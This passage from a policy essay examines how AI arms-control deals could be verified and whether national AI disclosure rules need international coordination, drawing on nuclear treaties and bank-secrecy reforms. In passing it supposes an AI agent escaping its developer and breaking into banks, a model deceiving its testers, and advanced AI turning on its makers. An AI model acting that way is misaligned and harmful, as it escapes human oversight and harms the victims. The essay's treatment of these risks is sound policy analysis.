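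The advantage a state gains from hidden chips also depends on what everyone else has. A member of the team argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A, because the open projects would stay far ahead, but might give it a large one if the rest of the world had shut AI research down. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons. Inspections can be a little less strict when the limit is a hundred warheads, since a few extra hardly matter, but not when the limit is zero. The reader replied that Plan A had its own weakness, because it would fill the world with data centres and robots that a secretly superior AI could take over.

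Money would not be much of an obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Delays might be a bigger problem. Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, engineers are behind schedule on much of the core technology or have not begun it. He also objects to the plan's supporters calling its verification system "trustless", because each government would still have to trust the monitoring devices, the inspectors and its rival's first declaration of its chips, and trust its rival not to use inspections for spying.

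A neutral inspector could in theory remove the tradeoff by reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides believe the inspector is competent and impartial. A sealed monitoring device would raise the same problem, because both sides would have to trust whoever built it.

### Showing compliance without a treaty

States can also open up without first agreeing on a treaty. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American seismologists, working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. American officials had long cited doubts about verification as a reason not to ban nuclear tests. In 1987 the Soviet government let members of the US Congress visit an unfinished radar station near Krasnoyarsk, which the US government said violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.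 Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it did.

In July 1989, American scientists placed a radiation detector on a missile launcher aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava, in the Black Sea, and confirmed that the launcher held a nuclear warhead. That month the Soviets also let visitors into a test site to see a laser that the Pentagon had described as a possible anti-satellite weapon, but that turned out to be far too weak for that use.

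These visits suggest that scientists can sometimes make inspection seem normal before diplomats agree on it. But Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, so the visits may have been a result of better relations as much as a cause. The openness was also uneven, as the US Navy took no part in the Black Sea experiment and would neither confirm nor deny that particular ships carried nuclear weapons.

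In 2025, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research studied how states could demonstrate compliance without a treaty, which is known as demonstrative verification. This approach eases security concerns because the state chooses what to reveal, but that also makes it less useful for transparency. A government could invite foreign scientists to watch a data centre for a month and confirm that it was only serving customers, while running a secret project elsewhere.

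The demonstration would be more convincing if the visitors chose where to go. Suppose a government lists 20 data centres and is breaking its promise at four of them. Visitors who pick five at random have about a 72% chance of picking at least one of the four. But they cannot pick an unlisted site, so a demonstration still needs an independent count of chips.

South Africa is an encouraging example. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and in 1993 invited international inspectors to go anywhere at any time, and the inspectors were satisfied. But South Africa had little left to protect, whereas an AI power would be opening an industry it still hoped to lead. Such demonstrations would probably work best for modest claims about civilian sites, such as that a company had stopped a particular training run.

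### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. To balance transparency against secrecy, the treaty let inspectors count the warheads on a missile but let the host cover them first to hide their design.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had recently struck Russian bomber bases, and President Putin said it was absurd for the West to help with such attacks and then ask to inspect the same kind of site. The accusation was convenient for him, but it fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well. Although the treaty could still be verified by the same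 procedures, what an inspector might learn at a bomber base had become more dangerous to Russia. Monitoring that is safe when countries sign an agreement may become unsafe if their relations worsen.

An AI agreement could end the same way. Friedman cites the *AI 2040* team's own estimate of a 48% chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk were constant. The team estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to succeed, so the deal would have about an even chance of failing first.

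The plan is meant to make a collapse less dangerous. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal broke down, the two sides should destroy the data centres built since the deal began, so that neither could use them to race faster than before. To make this possible, each country would put its new data centres within the other's reach. Friedman's examples are Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

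The arrangement would give each government a powerful way to punish its rival for cheating, which it could also use to hurt its rival for any other reason. In a critique of *AI 2040*, 1a3orn doubts that either would put so much of its economy at the other's mercy. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' data centres. Friedman adds that in a false alarm each side might rush to strike before it lost the chance. Data centres are very hard to hide or move, unlike the missile submarines that made the Cold War more stable.

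### A prize that ends the contest

Nuclear arms control rested on the fact that neither superpower could win a nuclear war. A country that hid fifty extra warheads would still have faced destruction if it used them. Advanced AI might be different if the first state to build superintelligence could disarm its rivals and keep them weak permanently. In that case, the argument goes, states racing to build it would have no basis for restraint. States keep agreements partly because they fear what the other side will do later, and the winner of this race would no longer have that fear.

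Believing that AI is dangerous does not by itself answer this argument. In the AI Futures Project's thread, one participant hoped that fear of AI would stop both countries from attempting a covert project. Another replied that fear would only make them agree on a lower limit, and that each could still gain power by secretly exceeding it. The first answered that countries sometimes keep their word even against their interest. That is true, but it is risky to rely on when the power to be gained is permanent.

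A better reason not to cheat is that the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. Suppose victory is worth 1,000, getting caught is worth −40, and losing control of the AI is worth −1,000. A government that sees a 10% chance of losing control expects to gain 800 by cheating undetected, and it would take about a 95% chance of detection to deter it. If it sees a 40% chance, the expected gain falls to 200 and the threshold to about 83%. At 50% or more, cheating isn't worth it even with no chance of detection.

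Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its makers, and he told Rodriguez and Cox that this makes it very different from nuclear weapons, which hardly ever threaten their owners. If both governments came to agree with him, they might need much less monitoring than the potential gains from advanced AI suggest. Evidence about whether developers can control their models could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections. But if alignment research went well, cheating would look safer and the two governments would need to watch each other more closely.

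Friedman doubts that agreement about the danger would be enough. Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled to stronger AI under foreign inspection. The two countries would also have to settle who keeps the lead and who gets access to the research, and terms generous enough for China may be unacceptable to the United States. Verification can detect cheating, but it cannot settle what each side should get. The *AI 2040* team also expects agreement to be difficult and, according to Rodriguez and Cox, puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at between 5% and 20%.

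Friedman would start with narrower promises, such as advance notice of certain activities, limited visits to declared civilian data centres, joint tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A state would gain less by breaking one of these than by breaking a general limit on AI, so a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter it, and inspectors would need to see less. These promises would let each government learn, while the stakes were still fairly low, how the other behaves when inspectors ask for something it would rather not show, though they would not stop a race for superintelligence.

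## Whether national disclosure rules must be coordinated

An ordinary disclosure law can be useful even if other countries don't pass one, because a government learns something about its own companies by making them report. A promise to limit AI, by contrast, is of little use to a country whose rival breaks it. California passed its disclosure law, SB 53, without waiting for other countries to act. But companies might escape such a law by moving, and a country might regret opening up its industry while others keep theirs closed.

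Governments can coordinate their rules in at least four ways:

- Identical rules put the same questions to developers in every country. The European Union's 27 members have this for general-purpose models. American states have come close, though their deadlines for reporting incidents differ.
- Under mutual recognition, the rules differ but a regulator accepts a report that a developer wrote for another regulator. The United States has long let foreign companies file accounts prepared under international standards instead of American ones.
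- Regulators can exchange information, usually in confidence, even if their rules differ. SB 53 lets California's officials pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but its list of recipients includes no foreign regulator.
- Under reciprocity, a country opens its developers to outside view only if another country does the same.

Identical rules make reports comparable, but any mistake in the rules then affects every country at once. Mutual recognition reduces paperwork, but a developer might then choose to report to the least demanding regulator.

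### The case for acting together

One argument for coordination is that developers could move sensitive work to countries that require less disclosure. A company that had to report every internal model in one country might train and use those models in another, and the first country would lose both the information and the jobs.

Another is that the first country to open up helps its competitors. Let b be what a country gains from seeing into its own companies, c what it loses because rivals see into them too, and r what it would gain from seeing into a rival's companies. Opening up alone is worthwhile if b > c. Opening up together is worthwhile if b + r > c. A country needs a partner when c lies between the two, that is, when

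b < c < b + r.

Suppose that a country that publishes its training methods gains b = 10 and loses c = 30, and that it gains r = 25 if the other country publishes. A country that publishes alone has a net loss of 20, while two countries that both publish have a net gain of 5 each. But a country that stays closed while the other publishes gains 25, so each has a reason to wait for the other to publish and then stay closed. An agreement would have to let each country detect that the other had stopped publishing, and stop too.

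For many disclosures, c is much smaller. Rivals learn nothing from a confidential report unless it leaks, and they learn little of commercial value from a public notice that a model deceived its testers. If such a notice has b = 10 and c = 2, the country should require it whatever other countries do. The first-mover argument therefore applies mostly to publishing methods, and it doesn't justify a government remaining uninformed about its own companies.

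The last argument is that incidents cross borders. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl in April 1986 before the Soviet Union had told its neighbours about the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents. An AI incident releases no radiation for a neighbour to detect. If an American company discovers that one of its AI agents has escaped and is breaking into banks in Barbados, officials there may have no way to trace the attack to its source until somebody tells them. A law in Barbados could not produce that warning, because the company that knows the facts is in America.

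### What happened to hidden bank accounts

Tax officials have tested the relocation argument on a large scale. During the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies pressed tax havens to sign treaties on exchanging bank information. A haven could satisfy the G20 by signing twelve, and some reached that number partly by signing with places such as Greenland and the Faroe Islands. The treaties mostly provided information on request, so a tax authority had to suspect someone before it could ask.

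France and Switzerland agreed to such an exchange in August 2009. According to the Financial Transparency Coalition's *The End Of Banking Secrecy?* (2012), somebody then taped one of the richest people in France discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with her wealth manager. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

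In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) examined whether many people did the same. They obtained unpublished figures from the Bank for International Settlements on the deposits that savers from each country held in 13 major havens. With these figures, they could compare changes in French deposits in Switzerland after the treaty with changes in deposits there from countries that had no treaty, and check whether French deposits grew in other havens that had not yet signed with France.

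Johannesen and Zucman find that a treaty between a country and a tax haven reduced the country's deposits in that haven by about 11%. Most of the money did not return home. They conclude that the crackdown moved deposits from havens inside the treaty network to those outside it, benefiting the least compliant havens. In the abstract of an earlier version, they write more cautiously that most evaders did not respond to the treaties at all and that the relocation was modest.

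Money moved in the direction the relocation argument predicted, but few people moved it. This is only partly reassuring, since evaders may have left their money in place because they did not expect a treaty that worked only on request to catch them. The figures also record only the immediate owner of a deposit, so they can miss a French saver who holds money through a company in Panama.

Governments later tried a much stronger approach, automatic exchange. Banks report foreign customers' accounts every year, and the tax authority passes the details to each customer's home country without waiting for a request. *When Bankers Become Informants* (2025) reports that the two main systems, America's Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) and the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, now cover more than 100 jurisdictions and close to $17 trillion.

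Using deposit data from 39 reporting countries between 1995 and 2018, Beer, Coelho and Leduc found in *Hidden Treasures* (2019) that automatic exchange cut foreign-owned deposits in offshore centres by 25% on average, while exchange on request had no significant effect. In the latest version of *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (2018), Casi, Spengel and Stage estimate the effect of the common standard at 11.9%. Their data end in the third quarter of 2017, as the first exchanges began, so they mainly capture people who acted in advance. They also observed money moving to a new destination, the United States, which has not joined the standard.

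The legal news site JD Supra reports an OECD finding that deposits in financial centres fell by 34%, or $551 billion, from their 2008 peak to early 2018. Disclosure rules may not explain the whole fall, since people had many other reasons to move money after 2008. Deposits are also an imperfect measure of whether savers declare their accounts, because a saver who starts doing so can leave the money where it is.

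Together, the studies suggest that wide automatic exchange worked better than a patchwork of treaties. They cannot show how much of the improvement came from including more countries, because countries also switched from reporting on request to reporting automatically at about the same time. A single country that switched to automatic reporting with a few partners might have gained some of the benefit, though the flow of money to America suggests that it matters which countries stay out.

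### Why a data centre is not a deposit

Moving abroad to avoid a disclosure law would be difficult for a frontier AI developer. It would need a site, a power supply, permits and perhaps 100,000 advanced chips, which few companies can make and whose sale the United States restricts. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China about 15%. The United Arab Emirates is building a very large data centre campus, but it depends on American chips and export licences. The United States has the most reason to worry that a disclosure law would drive companies abroad, but it could also stop many of them from leaving by withholding export licences.

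Companies can move work abroad without moving their buildings, however. Staff in California can run an experiment in a rented data centre abroad within minutes. A law that covers only activity in California would miss it, so disclosure duties should apply to a company's use of computers anywhere. Even then, the company might transfer the work to a foreign affiliate, so lawmakers would have to count affiliates too, as tax lawmakers learned to do over decades.

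The comparison with banks also fails for a more worrying reason. A bank reports on its customers, so the person with something to hide does not write the report, but AI developers mostly report on themselves. The nearest equivalent to a bank is a cloud company that rents out chips, which could tell regulators how many each customer had used, as banks report balances. But Google and Meta own much of their computing hardware, so no outside provider could report on their use of it. A tax official can also check a bank balance against a tax return, whereas somebody has to judge a developer's account of why its model is safe.

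Finally, tax authorities do well if they recover three-quarters of the hidden money, but if three out of four AI companies disclose their most dangerous internal models, the fourth may still cause an accident. Bank secrecy is thus poor evidence that AI companies will move abroad to avoid disclosure rules, but it does show why the designers of a disclosure system should worry about the largest non-participant.

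### What one large market can impose

The United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010 without waiting for other countries to agree. Foreign banks that refused to report their American customers would face a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States. Few banks could afford that, and many governments changed their secrecy laws so that their banks could comply. The United States has sent back less information than it receives, so a country with a big enough market can get transparency without giving much in return.

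The EU's AI Act uses similar pressure. It applies to companies that put a model on the European market, wherever they trained it, so American developers send reports to Brussels.

The strength of this pressure depends on how much the market is worth to the company. Suppose a disclosure rule costs a developer $1 billion in staff time and lost secrecy. The developer will comply to keep a market that brings in $5 billion of profit, but it will leave one that brings in $100 million. Eleven countries with markets of the smaller size could impose the rule jointly, since their markets together bring in $1.1 billion, but only if they required the same report or accepted one another's. If each required a different report, and each report cost another $1 billion, the company would leave all eleven markets. Identical rules and mutual recognition are therefore most useful to small countries, which otherwise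 have very little bargaining power.

Some politicians already think this way. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at a summit there in November 2026 that a government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". President Macron of France argued by video at the same summit that companies should have to accept a set of safety principles before entering a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

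Even when countries pool their market power, their influence over AI developers has limits. Governments have little influence over a model that the developer never sells, and European inspectors have no right to enter an office in San Francisco. A developer can also postpone a European launch, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. A powerful home government may also take the company's side. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American companies.

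### What passes between countries now

The oldest international arrangement for company reports comes from the G7 group of rich democracies. In 2023 its Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework to go with it. Companies answer a long questionnaire about how they find risks, test and secure their models, and handle incidents. The OECD published the first 20 sets of answers online that spring, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

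The questionnaire makes companies somewhat easier to compare, and a small country can use it for free. But governments don't share confidential information through it. A regulator in Norway, for example, sees only the answers that the public sees, and nobody audits them. Most of the answers describe procedures, so they would not reveal that a company had a new model or that something had gone wrong with an old one last week.

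National AI institutes exchange more technical information, such as test methods and results. In November 2024, nine national governments and the EU began working together in San Francisco in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Members have run joint tests, including one of how models behave in different languages. The early tests used models that anyone could download, which made sharing easy. In late 2024 the American and British institutes also jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Those two tests came closer to an exchange of private evidence, but both companies had agreed to them.

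Several governments now want to tell each other about AI accidents. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI passes certain thresholds. The United States and China did not sign. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting failures and near misses across borders. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) says the pilot would begin with common incident categories and a secure way to report. Expert talks are supposed to follow, but there is no timetable.

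The Paris Call of November 9, 2026 brought companies into the same effort. Six governments and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A list the Dutch government posted the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the company Sakana AI. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders.

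Who did not sign the Paris Call matters more than the exact number of signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Google must still report to the EU's AI Office, which is a stricter duty than the Call's.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits its signatories to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. Developers promise to disclose the abilities, limits and known risks of their models, but the text does not specify to whom, how soon, or whether this covers unreleased models. The declaration recognises "the value of" sharing timely incident information and of exploring whether a cooperation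 mechanism would help, but it does not require anyone to report incidents. It also sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

The version on the Canadian prime minister's website calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version also lists "verification". The difference is a small sign of how delicate the subject was.

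A fortnight later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a framework with wider membership. He wants governments to agree within a year on how it would manage AI risks, with independent oversight. It would include basic transparency requirements and common approaches to testing. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that they can learn from one another. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should also share methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

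This framework does not exist yet. The UN has a scientific panel that gives every government the same published evidence, and a global dialogue on AI governance. allAfrica reports that, according to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the dialogue's first meeting, in July, had never taken part in a discussion of AI. The panel can help those countries understand the technology, but it has no power to demand a company's records. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to meet his deadline.

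Countries could probably best act on these promises by exchanging incident reports, which are useful to the recipient and seldom reveal how to build a better model. They could keep their own deadlines and penalties as long as they agreed on what counts as an incident, named a contact office, and changed any law that stops officials from sharing reports abroad. They should also agree on what to publish afterwards. Tax authorities, for example, exchange enormous amounts of data that the public hardly sees, and *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (2025) calls for a standard way to clean the data and publish them country by country.

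### Which disclosures need partners

The table assumes that the country acting is one where frontier developers work.

| Disclosure | Can the country act alone? | What partners would add |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports on internal models | Yes, if the duty follows the company abroad | Fewer places for the work to go |
| Safety results for models on sale | Yes, as any large market can | Comparable reports and less paperwork |
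| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for people within its reach | Safe recipients in other countries |
| Incident reports | Only for incidents it can learn about at home | Warnings from abroad |
| Publication of training methods | It can, but rivals would benefit | Access to the rivals' methods |
| Proof that a rival is keeping a limit | No | The inspection itself |

The table is too optimistic for most countries. Norway can protect Norwegian whistleblowers and, with the rest of the European market, ask for safety results, but it cannot order an American company to report a model that nobody in Norway uses. It depends on American officials to collect that information and share it. The United States and China could each learn far more about their own developers without other countries' cooperation, and neither would have to share its files with the other. Other countries would still have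 to persuade them to pass on warnings.
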